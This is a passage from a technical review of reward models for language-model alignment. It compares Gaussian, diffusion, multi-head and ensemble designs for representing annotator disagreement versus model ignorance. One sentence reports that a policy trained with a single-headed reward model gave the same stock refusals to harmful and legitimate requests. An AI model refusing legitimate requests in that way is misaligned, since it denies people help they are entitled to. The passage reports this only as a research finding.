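A further problem with a Gaussian model is that preference pairs alone don't identify its means and standard deviations, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the Gaussian model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, the model predicts that A beats B 76% of the time whether their means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

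This doesn't undermine the 2023 results, because neither change affects $r^2$ or the order of the quantiles. But we can't tell how much disagreement a standard deviation of 10 represents unless something fixes the scale. Sparse data constrain the parameters even less, since one pair's vote share gives a single equation for two means and two standard deviations. When Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information beyond the means.

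Their solution is to add two anchor labels to each response, which record whether its quality reaches a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of reaching them, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the points where $\Phi$ equals those probabilities. Then $\mu - \tau_1 = \sigma z_1$ and $\mu - \tau_2 = \sigma z_2$, which gives

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

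In the table, 76% of the broad public puts the response above the lower threshold of 3.5, and 24% puts it above the higher threshold of 6.5. Then $z_1$ is 0.71 and $z_2$ is −0.71, so $\sigma$ is about 2.1 and $\mu$ is 5. The true values are $\sigma = 2$ and $\mu = 5$.

This method fails for the two camps because it assumes a bell curve. Half of the people put the response above both thresholds, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both zero and no finite $\sigma$ fits. If the thresholds are instead 2.5 and 7.5, everyone puts the response above the first and no one puts it above the second, so $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. The same divided public can therefore appear to disagree without limit or not at all, depending on where the developer sets the thresholds.

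In a simulation where they drew labels from the true distribution of scores, Fang and colleagues used the anchors to recover both the means and the standard deviations. On real preference data, they scored each response with one existing reward model or one language model, then converted the scores to labels using thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Labels made this way can't show how much people disagree about a response. Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with an exactly even vote, which removed some of the most contested cases.

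Accuracy did improve on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. After training on MultiPref, a small ordinary model scored 71.7% and a Gaussian model scored 73.2%. Adding anchor labels from the reward model Skywork raised the Gaussian model's score to 82.1%. Skywork itself scores 93.1%, so the gain may simply come from learning from a better model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on another dataset with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.8%, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own 81.7%. An ordinary reward model trained with the same extra labels would have been a fairer comparison.

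### Heads that can have two peaks

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the distribution's shape flexible. It updates the categorical form by taking the probability of each rating directly from a language model's output. Optional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" guide the probability towards the matching range of ratings. The paper lists as one of the method's advantages that it can represent several peaks, and therefore disagreement between annotators.

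Its loss shows that peaks can have other causes. If a pair has a single verdict, moving some of the chosen response's probability up one rating never reduces its predicted chance of winning. Training therefore pushes the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. Spread has to come from contradictory verdicts on the same or similar responses. Unlike the 2023 loss, this one gives no credit for ties, so a 50–50 vote fits best when the two distributions have no rating in common. For example, even if every annotator flipped a coin, A could end up with two peaks, with half its probability at the top rating and half at the bottom, while all of B's is in the middle.

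*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) starts from numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which carry more information than pairwise comparisons. The model predicts quantiles for each quality, and a second network weights the qualities to combine them into one distribution. If half the raters gave a response a 3 and the other half gave it a 7, the quantiles would stay at 3 up to the midpoint and then jump to 7. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object that the predicted quantiles can cross, so that the 30% quantile lies below the 20% one, and that estimates of the extreme quantiles are unstable.

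Wang and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts with random noise and removes it in ten steps to produce a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of rewards whose distribution can take any shape. One version learns from ratings. Another learns from preference pairs, which have no ratings, so the researchers make up ratings that put the preferred response one point above the rejected one. If two annotators disagreed about a pair and both votes stayed in the data, each response would have two different targets. The ideal output would then have two peaks, whether the disagreement came from conflict, noise or indifference.

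Wang and colleagues checked the shapes against individual human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, 28% of responses had ratings in separated clusters. They take this as evidence of structured disagreement, but small panels of raters also produce gaps by chance. Suppose ratings come from a single-peaked distribution, with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choosing each of the five scores, in order. Three ratings drawn from it leave an unused score between two used ones about 40% of the time.

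The diffusion model's output had several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point. The share rose to 55.5% when the ratings differed by two points or more, and to 63.2% when they included both low and high scores. The number of peaks therefore carries some information about disagreement, but the output often has several peaks when raters nearly agree and only one when they are polarised.

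### Who holds which view

Even a perfect distribution for each response does not show whether the people who like one response also like the other. Suppose half the public scores response A at 7 and half at 3, while half scores response B at 6 and half at 2. If the same people like both responses, everybody prefers A, by 7 to 6 or by 3 to 2. If the people who like A dislike B, and vice versa, half prefer A by 7 to 2 and half prefer B by 6 to 3. Each response has the same distribution in both cases.

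The reward models described here treat the two scores as independent when they learn from pairs. A categorical model with the correct distributions would predict that A wins 75% of the time, although the true figure is either 100% or 50%. Training on the votes would then improve the predicted probability by making the distributions less accurate. The 100% case is realistic because some annotators are more generous than others, so their scores for each response vary widely even though they all agree on the order.

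*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that for Gaussian scores, no number of pairwise votes can determine how the scores of three or more responses are correlated. For example, if all the mean scores are equal, either response in a pair is equally likely to win, whatever the correlations. Asking people to pick the best of three responses does provide that information.

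For example, suppose responses A and C are near-duplicates that appeal to half of the public, and B appeals to the other half. If people choose arbitrarily between A and C, every pair gets a 50–50 vote. When people choose among all three, B wins half the time, and A and C each win a quarter of the time. If the three scores were independent and had the same distribution, each response would win a third of the time.

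Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an efficient way to estimate the correlations, but a set of 1,000 responses has 499,500 of them, one for each pair.

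## What do separate scores for principles or groups preserve?

Each head of a multi-head reward model scores every response from one point of view, so the scores can show whether the people who like one response also like another. If half the public gives A a 7 and B a 2, and the other half gives A a 3 and B a 6, a separate head for each half preserves those scores. This takes only two scores per response, instead of a correlation for every pair of responses.

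### What a head can stand for

A head can stand for a named principle, an annotator or group of annotators, or a pattern the model found in unlabelled data.

ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), is an early reward model with heads for named principles. Its developers kept a language model fixed and trained a linear layer on top of it to predict ratings. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting reward models, reports that ArmoRM has 19 objectives and a gating layer that sets their weights for each prompt. This design needs many detailed ratings, and ArmoRM used more than 500,000.

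Recent systems often use fewer heads. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that handle images and text, uses separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. A policy trained with a single-headed reward model learned to give the same stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests. Parallel heads also worked better than a design in which a final head computed one weighted score from the other two.

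Heads for individual annotators come from research on classifiers. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, put one head per annotator on a shared language model to detect hate speech and emotions. In their hate-speech data, 18 annotators labelled 27,665 posts, with about three labels per post. Each label trained only the head for the annotator who gave it, but after training, all 18 heads could predict a label for any post. Disagreement among the heads tracked disagreement among the annotators better than standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty did. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites earlier versions of the idea from 2018.

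When an annotator labels only a few items, a separate head for that annotator has little training data, so newer work pools annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree, and reports better predictions than from majority labels or from modelling each annotator separately. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) uses demographic groups. It combines the text with one vector for the annotator's group and another for the group the text is about, and adds the outputs of two heads to predict how the annotator's group would judge the text. But a group head gives one prediction for the whole group, so it hides conflict within the group, as an ordinary reward model does for the public.

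### How several scores become one again

Suppose a user asks for a former colleague's private email address. Response A explains how to find it, and response B declines. In this example, with invented numbers, A scores 3 points higher than B on the helpfulness head and 3 points lower on the harmlessness head. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would win 95% of judgements about helpfulness and 5% of those about harmlessness. Two almost identical refusals would score the same on both heads.

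The average margin is 0 in both cases, but the separate scores show that only the first is a conflict. They don't show whether the second is indifference or ignorance, because both heads could happen to give 0 to a pair unlike anything in the training data. The heads could also happen to give such a pair +3 and −3, which would look like a conflict.

Policy training usually needs a single number, so developers combine the heads' scores into a weighted sum. The weights are either fixed or set for each prompt by a small network called a router.

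| Margins for helpfulness and harmlessness | Equal weights | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0 | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2.4 and +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |

With equal weights, the conflict looks like indifference. A router that treats the email request as an ordinary question might assign weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined score then looks like one from a pair on which both heads favour A. A majority vote can also hide the conflict. If a third head for brevity gives A a margin of +0.1, A wins by two votes to one, although the deciding head barely distinguishes the responses.

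In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a classifier with 106 annotator heads to label posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and averaged the heads' probabilities. On posts that had divided the annotators, it was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier trained on majority labels. But it was less confident when wrong. On posts where annotators disagreed only about whether the text was hateful or offensive, its average confidence when wrong was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-label classifier.

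Lower confidence is appropriate for these posts, but the average doesn't show whether the heads disagree or are each uncertain. If half the heads give "hateful" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if every head gave 0.5. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority views that individual heads have learned. Their accuracy figures compare the combined prediction with one label per post, so they don't test the individual heads.

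Developers who save the separate scores can still find the conflict later. Merging the labels before training loses more. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small single-score models on the HH-RLHF data, a third each on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels and both. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialised models got right, the mixed model also got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. Even when the mixed model was right, its scores were closer to zero.

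This is a demanding comparison, since a developer would have to know which specialised model to trust on each item. But Tanwar and Atanasova also found a mechanism for the loss. Nearly half of the neurons they associated with helpfulness were also associated with harmlessness. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model, activity from the helpfulness and harmlessness models pushed its scores in opposite directions. Adding heads may not remove this competition, because it happens in the network below them. If that network is fixed, though, as in ArmoRM, the heads can't interfere with one another during training.

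### Written principles still need a rule

Some developers write down their principles and have a language model apply them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o pairs of responses and asked which response, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. They counted a conflict whenever two principles favoured different responses, so a single principle that weakly favoured the other response was enough. They found conflicts in 15–20% of the pairs in two safety datasets.

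They then checked which principle the human annotators sided with in each conflict, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model that scored principles instead of responses. The scores show which principles usually win, but a high-scoring principle can still lose in a particular case. Even when the principles favored the same response, annotators chose the other in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotators may have cared about something missing from the list of principles, or GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle.

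Companies' own rules conflict too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. More than 70,000 of them led to widely different behaviour across twelve models. All five OpenAI models in the study failed a check against OpenAI's published rules on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those on which the five disagreed strongly. The researchers traced some of these failures to principles that contradict each other. Language models did the checking, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

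A list of principles doesn't determine a decision without a rule for combining them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that rule matters. One language model generated principles that might explain the choices in a preference dataset. Another voted on each pair under each principle, choosing A, B or "not applicable". The researchers then changed only the method for turning these principles into a decision.

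In one method, a language model read the principles and chose a response. The others used the recorded votes by taking the majority, following the applicable principle that had been most accurate in training, or fitting decision trees. The researchers also repeated the experiment with refined principles, after discarding weak ones and rewriting others. The table gives averages over three datasets and six model set-ups.

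| Method | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with language-model judge, original | Agreement with language-model judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
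| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The language-model judge and the majority vote disagreed in 26.6% of cases with the original principles and 21.6% with the refined ones. With the refined principles, their accuracy was almost the same, so accuracy alone would not show how often they disagreed.

The combining rule may not explain the whole difference, because the judge read the principles afresh instead of using the recorded votes. Comparing majority vote with the most accurate single principle is cleaner, because both use the same votes. They disagreed in 16.6% of cases with the original principles and 14.3% with the refined ones. Ties aside, they can disagree only if some principles favour A and others favour B. So even with the refined principles, about one comparison in seven contained a conflict whose outcome depended on the rule.

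The votes also depend on which model applies the principles. When two language models both marked a principle as applicable, they agreed about 73% of the time on which response it favoured. When one model repeated the task, its answers matched its earlier ones about 81% of the time. A vote of +1 from one principle and −1 from another may therefore reflect noise in applying the principles as well as conflict between them.

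### Heads that find their own meaning

Detailed ratings and annotator identities are expensive, so some reward models try to discover different standards in ordinary preference pairs. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train several Bradley–Terry heads together. For prompt $x$, a router gives head $k$ the weight $w_k(x)$, and the predicted probability is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\text{sigmoid}\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big)$$

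The heads specialise because the head that best predicts a judgement is updated most by it. If two equally weighted heads assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the annotator's choice, the first accounts for 80% of the total and so gets 80% of the weight in the update. After this stage, the developer adds context, such as an instruction to judge clarity, and adjusts the router with 50 examples per attribute.

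Shen and colleagues prove that when groups differ, a single Bradley–Terry score has an error that a larger model can't remove. Suppose half of the public chooses A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A single score does best by predicting 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, while a model told which half is judging could reach 0.33. For this pair, a mixture that isn't given the group must also predict 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 too. To do better, it needs a prompt or other context that reveals whose standard applies.

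The researchers used attributes of the text as the standards. They turned each HelpSteer2 pair into one judgement per attribute, so a response could win on correctness and lose on verbosity. They removed the attribute names and left out of the training data any pair on which all the attributes agreed. The heads therefore had to separate conflicts between attributes that were deliberately built into the data, which may be easier than separating the views of different people.

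### PRISM's Gaussian experts

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) keeps MiCRo's two stages and adds a variance to every score. This reward model, which is unrelated to the dataset of the same name, is designed to record conflict in the differences between heads and ignorance in the variances.

A fixed reward model with three billion parameters first converts the prompt and response into a vector. Eight heads, or "experts", each turn this vector into a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ between 0.3 and 5. Expert $k$ then predicts

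$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mu_k(A) - \mu_k(B)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\left(s_k(A)^2 + s_k(B)^2\right)}}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a margin that shrinks as the variances grow. If the margin is 3 before shrinking, the probability is 95% when both standard deviations are 0.3 and 66% when both are 5. A large variance also reduces how much each judgement changes the expert's means.

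In the first stage, all the experts have equal weight and compete to explain the judgements, as in MiCRo. Zhou and colleagues then freeze them, so that later training can't change what they have learned, and train a router to choose weights from the prompt and any context. The final prediction compares every expert's score for A with every expert's score for B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_k \sum_l w_k(x)\,w_l(x)\,\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_k(A) - \mu_l(B)}{\sqrt{s_k(A)^2 + s_l(B)^2}}\right)$$

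A weakness of this formula is that nothing aligns the experts' scales, because the first stage never compares one expert's scores with another's. Suppose two equally weighted experts with small variances both score A 3 points above B, but one expert's scores are all 10 points higher than the other's. The formula gives A about a 75% probability of being preferred to B, although both experts strongly prefer A.

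The final probability can also hide a conflict. Suppose two experts have equal weights and both score B at 0. If one scores A at 3 and the other scores it at −3, the final probability is 0.5, the same as if every score were 0. As with simpler heads, the conflict is visible only in the experts' separate outputs.

### What the accuracy results measure

PRISM had the highest average accuracy on all four tests in the main comparison.

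| Test | Ordinary single score | MiCRo | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| RewardBench | 89.9% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench | 68.6% | 70.8% | 72.9% |

Much of the single-score model's large deficit on RPR may come from information missing from its training data. RPR is a synthetic dataset in which every preference reverses under some other criterion. In one example, which of two pieces of advice on painting a mountain range is preferred depends on whether the criterion is symbolism or emotional use of colour. PRISM and MiCRo learned from examples that included the criterion, while the single-score model trained only on the judgements.

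PRISM's average lead over MiCRo is smaller, between 0.8 and 2.1 points, and it does not lead on every attribute. On HelpSteer2, PRISM was more accurate than MiCRo about correctness (77.8% against 71.4%) but less accurate about helpfulness (77.2% against 83.2%). PRISM's comparison also omits a version of MiCRo that sets its weights from 16 labelled test examples per attribute. Shen and colleagues reported 89.7% on RPR for that version, compared with PRISM's 83.2%.

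The correlations between experts are more direct evidence about conflict. On RPR, the eight experts formed two blocks, and experts in opposite blocks tended to prefer opposite responses. Some experts were best at judging humour and storytelling, and others at judging rigour and factual accuracy, although the first stage used no attribute labels. PRISM can therefore recover opposing standards when a dataset contains them.

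However, RPR contains those reversals by design. On HelpSteer2, the correlations were mostly positive. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* describes a similar problem in policies, where models trained separately for correlated values end up similar, so changing the weight of one can affect the others. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the experts' disagreement with repeated human judgements of the same response, a comparison Wang and colleagues made for their diffusion model.

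### Is the variance ignorance?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the variance measures ignorance by comparing familiar and unfamiliar data. The average variance was 25% higher on RewardBench, which PRISM had not trained on, than on HelpSteer2. A measure of ignorance should be higher on unfamiliar data, but the increase could also come from RewardBench's different tasks or from a larger share of hard or divisive pairs.

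PRISM's training also raises the variance when labels conflict. Suppose an expert gives A a 95% chance of winning, but only 70% of annotators choose A. Raising the variance moves the prediction closer to 70%, which reduces the loss. This remains true even with a million annotators, when the vote split is no longer uncertain. Zhou and colleagues derive the effect for a single mistaken prediction and describe it as the expert "admitting ignorance" on conflicting data.

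Siththaranjan and colleagues interpreted nearly the same quantity differently. Using the standard approximation behind PRISM's formula, one can rewrite the prediction of a single expert as

$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_k(A) - \mu_k(B)}{\sqrt{2.55 + s_k(A)^2 + s_k(B)^2}}\right)$$

The only difference from their mean-and-variance formula is the constant 2.55, which represents the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model. Yet Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the variance to hidden context, not ignorance.

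PRISM's use of several experts could justify the new interpretation, because opposed means can represent conflict and might leave the variances to represent mostly ignorance. But the votes don't guarantee this separation. If a pair splits the public 50–50, two equally weighted experts can fit the vote equally well with narrow distributions and margins of +3 and −3, or with margins of 0 and any variances. Data from other pairs may favour one solution, but not necessarily the one that matches the annotators.

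A direct test would need familiar and unfamiliar pairs with several votes each, and both groups would need to include agreed and contested cases. If PRISM works as intended, its variance should rise on unfamiliar pairs, contested or not, and opposition between experts should rise on contested pairs, familiar or not. Adding training labels for the unfamiliar pairs should then lower the variance but leave the opposition in place. The published experiments don't include this test, so they don't establish that PRISM separates conflict from ignorance.

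## Can a model report conflict and ignorance as two separate quantities?

The usual way to estimate ignorance is to train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. Unlike the specialised heads of a mixture such as MiCRo, the members all learn the same task from the same data, so in principle they should differ only where the data don't determine the answer.

Suppose a thousand annotators split evenly over a preference pair. Training pushes every reward model in an ensemble towards a probability of 0.5, so their predictions are similar. On a pair unlike anything in the training data, their predictions can differ because they depend on accidents such as random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The average prediction can therefore show conflict among annotators, and the spread between predictions can show ignorance.

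### What ensembles of reward models measure

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same dataset. The models' scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. They attribute such variation partly to the small size of preference datasets and partly to randomness in training. Some of the spread may be meaningless, since a model's preferences depend only on the differences between its scores.

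For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, keeps each ensemble member's scores centred on zero. It tested two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a Bayesian method with a single linear head. Each method gives a response a score and an interval around that score. No method was consistently best, and the size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most.

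The comparison counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, so it doesn't test whether the methods keep ignorance apart from conflict. Intervals of ±0.2 around scores of 1.0 and 1.1 overlap because the responses are nearly tied, while intervals of ±2 around scores of 0 and 3 overlap because the model has little information about the responses. The comparison counts both predictions as unconfident.

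The Bayesian head does keep conflict out of its ignorance estimate, because of a shortcut. A fixed language model turns each response into a vector $z$, and the uncertainty of its score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}})(z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}})^\top + \lambda I$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs and $\lambda$ is a constant. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves $H$ unchanged, so $u$ doesn't depend on how anyone voted. If $z$ is a single number, $\lambda$ is 1 and the responses in every training pair differ by 1, a response with $z = 1$ has an uncertainty of 1 before training and 0.1 after 99 pairs, whether the annotators agreed or not. The full Bayesian formula also weights each pair by the predicted preference, but *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the weights to save computation. The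 estimate is only as good as the vectors. If the language model gives a new moral question nearly the same vector as a familiar one, $u$ will be too low.

### How the entropy split mixes the two estimates

Researchers often divide an ensemble's uncertainty using entropy, which for a choice between two responses runs from 0 bits when the prediction is certain to 1 bit when the probability is 0.5. For $M$ members with predictions $p_m$ and an average prediction $\bar p$, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard split as

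$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part, $I$, is what remains of the total after subtracting the members' average entropy. It is 0 if all the members make the same prediction. Four invented cases show when the split works:

| Pair | Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
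|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, annotators agree | All 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Familiar, annotators split evenly | All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, members confident | Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar, members hesitant | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The split gives sensible results for the first three pairs but fails on the last. The formula attributes 94% of that pair's uncertainty to a spread in people's answers, even though nobody has judged the pair. This could easily happen in practice, since *RewardUQ* found that the predictions of smaller reward models cluster around 0.5.

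Both estimates are also higher for the hesitant pair than for the familiar pair on which annotators agree. If a dataset contains many pairs of these two kinds, the estimates rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

Splitting variance instead of entropy doesn't solve this. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance split, partly because the epistemic part of the entropy split isn't always largest under complete ignorance. But for the hesitant members, the aleatoric part of the variance is still 0.23 out of a total of 0.25.

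The right name for the members' differences also depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. If the developer will deploy only one of the confident members that disagree about an unfamiliar pair, their disagreement measures the risk of choosing the wrong one. If the developer deploys their average instead, the combined model predicts 0.5, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the disagreement becomes part of the entropy of that combined prediction.

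### A preference and an amount of evidence

A single model can also output its preference and the evidence behind it separately. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, designed a reward model that reads a preference pair together with some example judgements, which indicate what standard to apply. It gives each response a utility $u$ and an evidence score $s$, and combines them as

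$$\mu = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \tau = \text{softplus}(s_A) + \text{softplus}(s_B) + 1$$

Softplus turns any number into a positive one. The output is a Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau)$, over the probability that A is preferred to B. Its mean is $\mu$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\tau+1)}$.

A Beta distribution can distinguish a pair of responses that nobody has judged from a pair with many votes, evenly split. Beta(1,1) represents the unjudged pair. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.29, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. In ordinary Bayesian updating, each vote adds 1 to one of the two parameters, so 49 votes for each response turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(50,50). The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and about 95% of the distribution lies between 0.4 and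 0.6.

It can't show whether conflict or noise caused the split. As Saravanan and colleagues proved, that takes repeat answers from the same annotators.

In this reward model, $\tau$ doesn't count votes anyway. The loss has one term that favours the observed choice and another that pulls the output back towards Beta(1,1). The pull has strength $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of example judgements in the input. Hong and colleagues prove that for a pair with one verdict, the loss is lowest at

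$$\tau = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of the chosen response. With $\lambda = 1$, one example gives $\tau = 3$ and $\mu = 0.67$, and sixteen examples give $\tau = 18$ and $\mu = 0.94$. If the votes on the pair split evenly, the same calculation with sixteen examples gives $\mu = 0.5$ and again $\tau = 18$, whether two people voted or two million.

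So $\tau$ reflects how many examples the model has been given of the standard it should apply. This fits the paper's description of the examples as evidence about a shared criterion rather than repeated votes on the pair. Increasing the number of examples improved the preferences, raising accuracy on RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8%. But that result concerns $\mu$, and the loss does not directly train the model to lower $\tau$ on an unfamiliar pair.

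### Intervals of probability

A credal set is a set of probability distributions compatible with what is known. For a choice between two answers, it can be an interval of probabilities for one of them. A well-measured even split might give 0.48 to 0.52, and ignorance might give 0.1 to 0.9, with both intervals centred on 0.5.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, used such intervals in a classifier called CREDENCE. It first predicts concepts people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict an overall label. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer writes, "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." If a classifier gives a 60% probability that this is praise, the reason could be that it has seen too few sentences with "I suppose" or that readers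 disagree about the sentence.

CREDENCE passes each text through a fixed language model and then through five heads that predict the concepts. The lowest and highest predictions form the interval, and the variance between heads measures ignorance. The interval is not guaranteed to contain the true share of readers, because its width depends on how many heads there are and how much their designs differ. A separate output, trained on texts that several people labelled, estimates ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ambiguity directly from several annotations of each item, but a new text has no annotations, so a model has to predict its ambiguity.

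On CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, the variance between CREDENCE's heads correlated with prediction errors at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary ensemble. These figures are for the smallest language model tested. The ambiguity output correlated with its human target at 0.74, compared with 0.35 for the ensemble's aleatoric estimate. That advantage is unsurprising, since only CREDENCE learned from annotators' disagreement. On GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion categories, CREDENCE's correlation was only 0.18.

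The human target on CEBaB was the share of annotators who answered "unknown" about a concept, which doesn't measure conflict. For example, if a review doesn't mention noise, all the annotators may answer "unknown" about noise, making the share 100% even though they agree completely.

### Heads that learn from different loss terms

A related paper, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026), also gives ignorance its own head. A fixed language model produces a vector, and different projections of it feed a concept head, an ignorance head and an ambiguity head. The ignorance head learns to predict the concept head's errors, and the ambiguity head learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' labels. For example, if three of five annotators answer "positive" and two answer "unknown", the ambiguity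 head's target is 0.67, using natural logarithms. The loss term for each of these two heads updates only that head.

Across five datasets, the correlation between the ignorance and ambiguity estimates was 0.05 to 0.08. Standard methods gave 0.75 to 0.84, and earlier credal methods gave 0.58 to 0.63. But the main experiments also penalized the correlation itself. This penalty depends on both outputs, so it reconnects the heads that the design is meant to separate.

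In CEBaB runs without the penalty, the correlation was still low (0.12 to 0.23), but the ignorance head's correlation with prediction errors never exceeded 0.03, compared with 0.35 in the main experiment. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the classifier was also much less accurate in these runs (about 59% instead of 82%).

Prediction error is a doubtful training target for the ignorance head. If annotators split evenly and the concept head correctly predicts 0.5, its error is 0.5 whichever label it is compared with, and more data can't reduce it. If 99% of annotators agree and the concept head predicts 0.99, the average error is only 0.02. The ignorance head therefore learns to output higher values for contested items, even when there is nothing left to learn about them.

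The paper gives only indirect evidence that more data reduce the ignorance estimate. When the training data grew from 25% to 100% of the dataset, the average size of the ignorance head's training gradient fell from 0.687 to 0.646. Gradient size measures how strongly training was still changing the model, not how much ignorance the head estimated.

### A routing rule for preference data

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* (2026) applies this approach to preferences. Its credal model learns the population's average preference and how widely preferences vary. The two quantities have separate gradient paths, so errors in one do not directly change the parameters behind the other. The model is meant to distinguish items on which people's values differ from items with too few judgements.

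On synthetic data, where the true answers are known, the model ranked items by ignorance substantially better than the baseline and matched it in recovering aleatoric uncertainty. On a subset of HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, the two estimates were less correlated than in the baseline, where they were strongly correlated. The paper also proposes a rule for deciding whether to add annotators for an item or preserve the disagreement. In a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, the rule sent items in the predicted direction.

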